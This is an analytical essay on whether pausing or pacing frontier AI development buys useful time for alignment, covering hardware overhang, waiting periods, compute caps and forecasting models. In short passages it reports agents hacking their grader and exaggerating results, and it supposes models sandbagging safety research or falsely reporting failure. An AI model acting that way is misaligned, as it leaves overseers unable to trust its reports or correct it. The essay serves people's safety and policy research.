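Gloor also thought developers should slow down early. If they slow too early, they can try again later, but slowing too late may be disastrous. Limiting compute also can't prolong the critical period indefinitely, because algorithms keep improving. In the example above, suppose the half of the growth that continues during the pause is algorithmic and developers may use it. A pause that starts halfway through the critical period would then end just as ordinary-sized training runs reached the dangerous level. There would be no jump, but the compute limit would no longer protect anyone.

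### A model in which a pause backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, another LessWrong post, treats investment, chip efficiency and software efficiency as three pools of possible improvement. In this model, the take-off starts once developers have drawn a fixed total from the pools, so if they have drawn less from one by then, they must have drawn more from the others.

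During the take-off, AI researchers can use up the software pool much faster than they can the other two, because improving software doesn't require building a supercomputer. The peak speed therefore depends mostly on how much software improvement is left and how many AI researchers are available to find it. Larger training clusters can run more of these researchers. In the model, a hundredfold increase in investment lets a developer run ten times as many copies of the finished AI on the cluster that trained it.

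When the author tripled the rate at which developers use up the investment pool before the take-off, the peak speed rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the effect of extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. These speeds are not forecasts. The author chose several of the inputs more or less arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the work and warned that it might be wrong in important ways.

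Even so, the mechanism is useful, and it does not count against every pause. In the model, a pause backfires by leaving more software improvements to be made quickly once the take-off starts, as a ban on software research would. A limit on training compute that allowed software research to continue would instead slow the take-off, because developers would enter it with less software improvement left and smaller clusters. The model also gives a reason not to hurry by spending more, since doing so doubled the peak speed.

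One commenter objected to treating the investment pool as fixed, because it grows as the world makes more AI chips, doubling every couple of years, so spending quickly now gives it less time to grow. The author agreed to try to correct this. Another commenter pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of a take-off only if nobody is controlling it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want AI development to stop. They respond to the argument for hurrying in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the version they discuss, the argument is that if the smartest AI always needs most of the world's hardware, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of such AIs.

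Their first objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but still too quickly for other animals to adapt. Similarly, one AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be just clever enough to invent much better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow. They think there is a lot of room for improvement, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about 100 watts. But we can't estimate from the comparison with evolution how many months people would have.

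A more concrete objection is that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. This hardware overhang appears after every large training run, so hurrying can't remove it. But a pause could make it bigger if the next cluster is larger than it would otherwise have been.

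Yudkowsky and Soares also think the argument misses the main problem, which is that developers grow AIs without knowing how to make them care about what the developers want. Growing more AIs sooner, they say, does nothing to solve this. They expect alignment to take a long series of steps, each building on the one before. If so, a year's pause is valuable even if a jump follows. Someone who expects researchers to learn mainly from new models will value the pause less.

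### Whether algorithms need bigger training runs

A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements, such as better optimisers, from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

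They then trained models of several sizes, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger models of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the gains on a logarithmic scale.

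If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas is the effect of using a few good ideas at larger scale. A limit on training runs would then hold back both factors. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relies on a similar link. In its model, halving compute growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. But the model rules out a software-only take-off, which is what many people fear most.

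There are good reasons to treat these results cautiously. The *Least understood driver* review notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Developers could still improve their data under a limit on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A limit that covered only the largest runs would not restrict those experiments.

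### Whether chip production would slow

Chip supply is still growing fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If chip production continued at this pace during a pause, a lot of hardware would build up.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, chip research, data centres and skilled staff together. Developers would then have to rebuild these partly in sequence, which takes time. It adds that an overhang leaves researchers with less time only if developers can use it up faster than the take-off would otherwise have gone. If the take-off would have lasted a couple of years anyway, developers would have to use up the overhang within months for researchers to lose time.

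Commenters replied that people would still want to use the models that already exist. Figures on chip use support this. The five largest AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its share for research and training. If the other four split theirs the same way, research and training at all five took less than a quarter of the total. The rest was used to run chatbots, recommend videos and do many other jobs that could continue during a pause.

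But companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to run on them. AI investment now takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the build-out, so they might cut back sharply if they expected a long pause. Leicht's prediction of a crash is plausible for an indefinite halt, but much less so for a pause of a few months, because companies would already have ordered their chips and would want them afterwards.

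Even if sales stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep rising. The stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of all the computing power ever sold was sold that year. Another year of sales at the same level would have increased the stock by two thirds. A pause would have to cut chip production heavily to prevent hardware from building up.

Developers couldn't necessarily use all of this at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that building a very large data centre takes one to three years, although xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Money left unspent during a pause would therefore take time to turn into computing capacity. Chips already installed for customers are a bigger worry, because a developer willing to lose the revenue could move them to training.

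Compute that keeps growing during a pause is also a worry before the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind a leader and secretly breaks an agreed pause. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because its compute has kept growing.

Developers don't have to use the extra chips to go faster, however. In Gan's model of a single lab, half of the compute normally goes to capabilities research. If compute grows fourfold a year, then after a one-year pause the lab could follow its original schedule, a year late, with only an eighth of its compute, and use the rest for safety research or customers. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would need a fifth. A regulator would have to enforce the reduced share, because a lab that went back to using half of its chips would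 start catching up immediately.

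## How much time different kinds of slowdown buy

A month-long restriction usually delays dangerous AI by less than a month, because developers continue whatever work the restriction allows. A company that postpones a big training run can keep testing ideas on small models. If it can't use its newest model for research, it can use the previous one.

In November 2026, Amodei specified how long his proposed slowdowns would last. Within two days, forecasters had estimated how much time these would gain. Their estimates ranged from a couple of days to about five months.

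### What Anthropic did and what it proposed

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

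Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it may not use that model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that staff can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei described these steps as experiments and did not commit to them permanently.

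Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He compared it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers have to wait for those models, but Anthropic's own researchers don't, so this probably delays dangerous capabilities very little.

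### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress at a leading AI company. Its main inputs are the company's computing power and the work of its human and AI researchers. Their research makes the company's software more efficient, which increases effective compute. That increase makes the AI better at research, which speeds up further software improvements.

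The model tracks two research skills. Coding ability determines how quickly a company can set up experiments. Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. As AI gets better at coding, further gains in coding matter less because the company has limited compute for running experiments. Progress then depends mostly on taste.

The simulation passes four main milestones:

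- An *automated coder* can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* has the research taste of the best human researcher as well, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A *superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

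To predict when the automated coder would arrive, the forecasters first extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. But nobody knew what task length would show that AI could replace the whole coding staff. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers.

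Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up or slows down much as in Davidson's toy example, depending on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If taste improves too slowly, the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different plausible inputs. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls before reaching it.

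### Why six weeks buys two or three days

According to Lifland, the six-week training delay in this model pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The delay is so short because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its other research. In most of the simulations, the majority of progress comes from better software, much of which staff can develop on smaller models. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data increase effective compute tenfold a year, and at that rate six weeks of progress adds about 30%. The model that Anthropic starts training in January should therefore be better than the one it would have started in November.

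Anthropic mostly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research, and it loses this only once. If it had stopped all its capabilities research for six weeks, it would have fallen nearly six weeks behind its own schedule.

The delay is still useful because it gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks before the new model exists, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. The estimate of 2–3 days also leaves out the effect of moving staff from capabilities work to safety work.

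### Why waiting periods add up

In the model, a 14-day wait gains more time than a six-week training delay, because the wait is repeated with every new AI model while the training delay happens only once. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the take-off, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later and top-expert-dominating AI about four weeks later.

Each wait delays the next model by less than the wait's full length, though. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast. During a 14-day wait with the old model, the company does 28 days' worth of unaided research. With the new model, it would have done 56. After the wait, the company uses the new model to make up the missing 28 days' worth in 7 days, so the next model arrives 7 days late.

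More generally, if a wait of *w* days ends before the company can finish the next model, it delays that model by

*w* × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed).

If a new model made research only 10% faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait would delay research by little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore add very little time while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last, but they add much more once the models start improving quickly.

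In a simpler calculation, Häggström supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before it lost the ability to stop, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He considered this estimate generous, but still found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. By the formula above, six waits would gain only 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research.

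Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They attributed both short delays to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
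|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

The figures differ mainly because they measure the delay at different points. Superintelligence is the last of these points, so a company has gone through more waits by then, and the later waits set it back more because models are improving faster. The estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model.

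They compared their result with the delay Amodei hoped for in his September essay, where he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait adds about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year of delay would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require longer, because the 60-day wait adds less delay per day than the 14-day one. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had already suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

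The estimates for a 60–90 day wait are also generous, as Lifland says, because they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its model in many steps, each too small to count.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would close this gap. A checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) would need its own wait if any model in its family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new one. The wait would start when the company sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, so that it can't secretly change the model afterwards. The wait would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because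 some faults in more capable models may only show up in longer tests.

Under this proposal, the company may keep training the model while it waits. A stricter rule could forbid that too, but annawang thought companies would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate unused, as they would in a pause.

### What a compute cap buys

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the take-off by a year. That is about three times Gould and Bostock's figure for a 60-day wait, but the cap is far more drastic. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would take away more than three quarters of that compute.

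Progress would slow by less than that. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumed for a lab that pauses, this company would work at just under half its former speed, and a year's progress would take about two years. This roughly shows how a cap could add a year, although Larsen and Dean's calculation is more complicated.

The cap also requires somebody to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities even slightly, including experiments, data preparation, running AI agents that help with either, and safety research that improves capabilities by accident. They admit that many cases are hard and that they are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more lasting.

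The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on where the freed compute goes. Larsen and Dean give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute. The share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for other research, including safety, rises only from 4% to 11%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that slowing capabilities research may add little to the benefit of doing more safety research. Its model compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay dangerous capabilities at all. But if the company does most of the extra safety work early, doing so still cuts the probability of catastrophe in the baseline case from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. The best rule Gan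 tested that also cut capabilities research lowered that probability by at most one more percentage point.

If Gan is right, most of the benefit comes from the extra safety research, which a count of the days of delay leaves out. But his result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, and nobody has measured that well. If safety researchers are short of ideas or calendar time, extra chips would probably help much less.

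### Caps compared with waiting periods

Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) compared the two policies in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They call waiting periods "deployment lags" and also consider a freeze, which would permanently bar companies from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research. They found caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but thought they might well change their minds. They want both a cap and a lag or freeze, mainly because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more long-term benefits.

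The formula for waiting periods helps to explain this. If models made research only 10% faster every 60 days, a 60-day lag would slow research by about a tenth. If they doubled research speed every 60 days, the same lag would cut that speed in half. A lag therefore slows research by a larger fraction as the take-off speeds up. A cap removes most of the research compute on its first day, but the company can still use the rest to run its most capable new AI researchers.

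The two policies also leave companies with different resources to use later. When a cap ends, a company can move chips from customers back to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, raising research's share of chips from 15% back to 64% would more than quadruple the company's research compute and, on Gan's assumption, double its speed. Chip supply would also have kept growing during the cap. The company would have built up less of a reserve of unused algorithms than of chips, because it would have done less research, but it would have more easy software improvements left to find.

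When a 60-day lag ends, the company can immediately use models 60 days newer than before. Research gets a sudden boost, but only from two months of progress. No unused chips have built up, because the company kept training. Under a freeze, the gap between the company's best models and the ones it may use widens for as long as it trains better models, so lifting a freeze after two years could cause a much larger jump. Governments could soften these jumps by raising the cap or shortening the lag in stages.

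In December 2026, California senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would combine a cap with a lag. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model. During the lag, a company could train and test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The lag would start from the company's last change to the model's weights, so any further change would restart it.

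### How much research AI already does

Every estimate of what a waiting period gains depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026 METR investigated this at Anthropic, with unusually deep access. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

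Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Anthropic meets its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the speedup. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

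AI looked much less impressive when researchers tested it on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a trial by Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a new training method. Their results had to match those of a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method. After using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents also exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

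This result is compatible with METR's estimate. A company can move much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people decide what to try. In the AI Futures Project's model, such AI would be good at coding but still short of research taste.

The trial does raise a doubt about the new forecasts. When Lifland and his colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, AI in September 2026 typically had the research taste of a median human researcher. One might have expected agents with that much taste to do better. But a median researcher would probably also fail to match a successful published method on demand, and a single research problem is a very small sample. The trial may also soon be out of date, since METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were improving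 quickly and getting harder to measure.

If AI still lacks research taste, waiting periods will gain little time at first, because a company loses little by using last month's model. A compute cap would slow research immediately, since human researchers also need chips for their experiments.

### How far to trust the estimates

The forecasters warn against trusting their model too much. Data supports only some of its inputs, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, doesn't much trust its estimates of the length of the run-up, and he trusts its estimates of the speed of the take-off even less. The model also leaves out some ways AI could speed things up, such as designing better chips or automating the factories that make them. Partly for that reason, Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%,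 up from the model's 43%.

Small changes to the inputs can shift the forecast dates a lot. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to one uncertain number that can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The estimated delays should be less sensitive than the dates, because an error in such a number moves the date both with and without a waiting period. But the delays depend heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves, one of the things the forecasters know least about.

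The delays also apply only to the company that slows down. If a rival would have reached dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic alone barely changes when someone first reaches them.

The starting date may matter as much as the length of the restriction. The estimates for a 60–90 day wait and for a 15% cap both assume a start in January 2027, but the rules in Becker's bill would take effect in April. The simulations that matched METR's estimate for November gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, although the date moved later when the forecasters also accounted for slower progress in May. If February is right, the bill would come too late to lengthen the run-up and could only slow the take-off.

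## When time for alignment research is worth most

A slowdown that gains sixty days can do more good than one that gains ninety, if the sixty come when researchers can learn more. Suppose a pause adds *A* months before the critical period and removes *B* months within it. Let *E* be the value of an early month, meaning how much a month of research at that stage reduces the chance of catastrophe, and let *L* be the value of a late month, within the critical period. The pause helps only if

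*A* × *E* > *B* × *L*.

In the earlier example, the pause just before the critical period added twelve early months and removed six late ones. It breaks even if a late month is worth twice as much as an early one. If a late month is worth three times as much, the pause loses as much safety as six early months would have provided. If all months are worth the same, it gains that much.

The formula given earlier would be better if it compared the run-up with the critical period instead of the whole take-off. By the end of the take-off, AI may be beyond control and new findings may come too late to use. A pause that starts inside the critical period, like the halfway pause in the earlier example, directly adds late months. People who value late time have no reason to object to such a pause while it lasts, though they may fear the jump when it ends.

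### Capable models to study

Belrose, who argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, thought alignment research had stagnated when models were weak. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view this work achieved very little and may have done harm, because misleading ideas took hold and no experiment could refute them. Once capable language models existed, OpenAI and Anthropic soon learned to make them helpful and mostly harmless by training them on people's feedback. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier stagnation.

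Her explanation was that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Researchers have to see a fault, try a correction and check whether it worked, and they can't do this with faults that no existing model has. The history fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the field grew. Alignment was a tiny field before 2020 and has since gained many more people and much more money, so better models may explain only part of the progress.

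In the "Why Pace?" section of his September 2026 essay, Amodei uses similar reasoning to argue that a pause made little sense in 2023 but that slowing down does now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little such behaviour to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the program grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed.

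Belrose's objection is therefore weaker against a pause now than it was in 2023. She feared that researchers would be stuck with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. A pause in December 2026 would leave them with models that have serious faults nobody knows how to fix. Her objection would regain its force if the pause lasted until researchers had learned most of what they could from those models.

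### AI that does some of the research

Late months may also be worth more because AI can do some of the work. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that hiring people is slow and that later recruits are often less able than the first. Once an AI can do a job, anyone with enough money can employ as many equally skilled copies as they like. A slow take-off could give safety researchers a long period with such workers, provided that people can still control them.

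Forethought also expects developers to use trusted weaker models to monitor stronger ones, help train them, and protect important computer systems from attack. This is another reason to value a critical period with many small steps.

How much AI labour goes to safety depends on who owns it. In 2023, one commenter on LessWrong imagined that three companies had the most powerful models and that one of them, Anthropic, used its AI workers mainly for safety, so about a third of automated research would be safety research. If five less careful companies caught up over the next two years, the share would fall to an eighth, so it might be better for automated research to start early.

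There are still only a few leading companies, so there has been less dilution than the commenter feared. But a third was probably far too high to begin with. The company in Larsen and Dean's example spends sixteen times as much compute on capabilities research as on all other research, including safety. Persuading a few companies to change that ratio could increase the AI labour available for safety much more than hurrying would.

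### Work that takes years

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, accepts that some work has to wait. Nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs, for example, until somebody has written it. He uses "endgame safety" for the work people have to do just before dangerous AI exists, or even afterwards. But he sees no need to rush towards the endgame, since it will come anyway. He compares bringing it forward by several years to having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years and then go back to work.

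That comparison assumes that *B* is zero, meaning that waiting wouldn't shorten the endgame. After a commenter complained that people who favour hurrying rarely hold such a crude view, Byrnes added a reply to the overhang argument for hurrying. He thinks that argument depends on guessing which obstacles developers will meet in which order, and he doubts that anyone can guess this well. He also believes that existing chips would already allow a fast take-off once somebody knew how to build AGI, in which case hurrying can't use up the overhang.

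He has several reasons for valuing early time that do not depend on overhang:

- Conceptual research can take years however many people work on it, and persuading other scientists can take years more. The theory of evolution and plate tectonics gained acceptance partly because their most stubborn opponents died.
- Researchers may need complicated tools, which take time to design, build and debug.
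- A field that suddenly needs many more people has to hire less able ones or spend months training them.
- Early findings can influence which kind of AI developers build. Once one design is nearly finished, a safer alternative has little chance of catching up.
- Seeing a fault is not the same as knowing how to fix it. A hurried correction might only teach a deceptive AI to avoid getting caught, and if the proper solution is to start again with another design, there may be no time.

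AI researchers might shorten some of this work, especially the conceptual part. They would probably do less to speed up public acceptance, and they could not help with a safer design that nobody had begun.

Early months can also make later ones more productive. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety research, has grown by 10–25% a year. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows that much during a twelve-month pause, and that the pause shortens the critical period from twelve months to six. The larger field would do as much research in those six months as the original one would do in 6.6–7.5 months. The pause would then do harm only if a late month were worth at least 2.2–2.7 early ones, instead of two. This assumes that 25% more people do 25% more research, which is optimistic if Byrnes is right that some work cannot go faster.

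Forethought expects long run-ups to come with slow take-offs, whereas Altman pairs them with fast ones. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, both the run-up and the take-off will be slow. But this, too, is evidence about the technology rather than the effect of a pause, because a pause would lengthen the run-up without making the next improvement any harder.

### Recognising late time and making it last

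Someone who plans to slow down in the critical period has to notice when it begins. In 2023 Byrnes thought the endgame probably had not started, but he was not confident and wanted some people to prepare in case it had. The start is no easier to identify now. Anthropic and Cotra disagree about whether the company has reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and waiting for agreement about such a threshold could use up much of the period.

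The period may also be hard to prolong. Byrnes expects careful developers to be in a severe rush, because if they don't deploy AGI, somebody less careful probably will. He thinks delay will be harder to arrange then than it is today, because more governments and companies will see a sprint to AGI as feasible. Gloor gave a similar reason for slowing down early, which is that a limit on compute cannot hold back a crunch indefinitely while algorithms improve.

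These are good reasons to do early whatever can be done early, but they don't show that late months are worth less. If the critical period is short and nobody can extend it, each month in it is very valuable, and losing six of them to a pause would be a serious setback. Even if Byrnes's arguments are right, it still matters how much of the critical period a particular pause would remove.

### If the model does worse work on safety

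Plans to leave much of alignment research to late models assume that the models will do it properly. The LessWrong commenter who imagined three leading companies in a reply to Byrnes admitted that the argument for an early start depends on this assumption. The AIs would have to be able to do useful alignment research, and people would have to be confident that its results, such as plans for future AI systems, were not harmful. The commenter also worried that companies would automate whatever alignment research was easiest to automate and neglect central problems such as deception.

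A model might also secretly do poor safety work on purpose, perhaps because it objected to the task or had aims of its own, and this could change whether a pause helps. Suppose a late month is worth 2.4 early ones and half of that value comes from AI labour. If the AI workers did only half the safety work they were capable of, a late month would be worth 1.8 early ones, and a pause that adds twelve early months and removes six late ones would go from harmful to helpful.

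Lost output may be a smaller problem than false reports. A company that knows its AI workers are slow can use more of them. But if a model gives up on a good method and reports that the method failed, researchers may drop it, and extra copies of the same model would probably give the same false report. People would have to check the work, which brings back the shortage of human time that AI labour was supposed to relieve.

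This risk is a reason to spend time with each new model before depending on it, and it counts against a plan in which people do little until the models are good enough to take over.

### What extra months would pay for

Some of the most useful work in the meantime would be on the next generation of models rather than on superintelligence. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. The essay also strongly emphasizes automated alignment research, which needs models safe enough to trust with it.

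If alignment research needs a minimum amount of time at each stage, extra months at one stage can't fully replace months lost at another. Suppose researchers need three months with each generation of models, but a jump in capabilities leaves them only one month with the most dangerous generation. An extra year beforehand may not make up for the missing two months, even if researchers do more work in total.

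Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is an obvious use of extra time. Amodei wants something like a very precise MRI scan for AI. In an earlier essay, he wrote that recent breakthroughs gave this a real chance of success, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. Slowing capabilities would help interpretability catch up even if it progressed no faster. In his November essay, he wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, how carefully they train it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

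Researchers could also trace known faults to their causes. For example, OpenAI could repeat parts of the training of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, with different tasks or rewards, to find out why they did it. Such experiments need compute and people, but no new frontier model. Other researchers could test whether one model reliably detects when another is doing poor work on purpose. Meanwhile, the field could continue conceptual research and train new researchers.

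Most of this work can be done with the models of December 2026. An early month spent on it may therefore be worth nearly as much as a late one, which makes a pause now look better than any comparison based on 2023 models would suggest.

### Bostrom's model of when to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long the world should wait before launching superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

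In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine reduces everybody's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

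(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people go on dying. To get the longest life expectancy, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait only 3.9 years, until the risk is about 3%. If research removes just 1% a year, waiting isn't worth it at all.

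In a later version, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Bostrom assumes a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities. Progress slows again as they solve the easier problems. Based on these rates, the last column below shows the proportional fall in risk from a month, relative to that from a month before AGI.

| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year | Value of one month |
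|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0–20 years | 5–10% | 1 |
| Just after AGI becomes possible | 3.6 months | 70% | 11–23 |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 3–6 |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5–10% | About 1 |
| After that | No limit | 2% | 0.2–0.4 |

With these numbers, the effect of a pause depends on how long the late period would have been. If a pause adds twelve early months but shortens the late period from twelve months to six, it does harm, because each lost month is worth three to six early ones. If the late period instead shrinks from 36 months to 30, the pause helps, because the lost months are worth about as much as early ones. So people who expect a short late period have the most reason to fear a pause.

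Bostrom assumed these rates rather than measuring them, so the model can't be evidence that late time is worth more. The model also assumes that researchers study one finished system. In a real critical period, each new AI system might bring new faults and a new burst of progress, so late months would stay valuable for longer.

### What the model recommends

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away, research removes a tenth of the risk each year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, ending exactly when the period of fast safety progress does. The launch would still have about a 15% chance of killing everyone.

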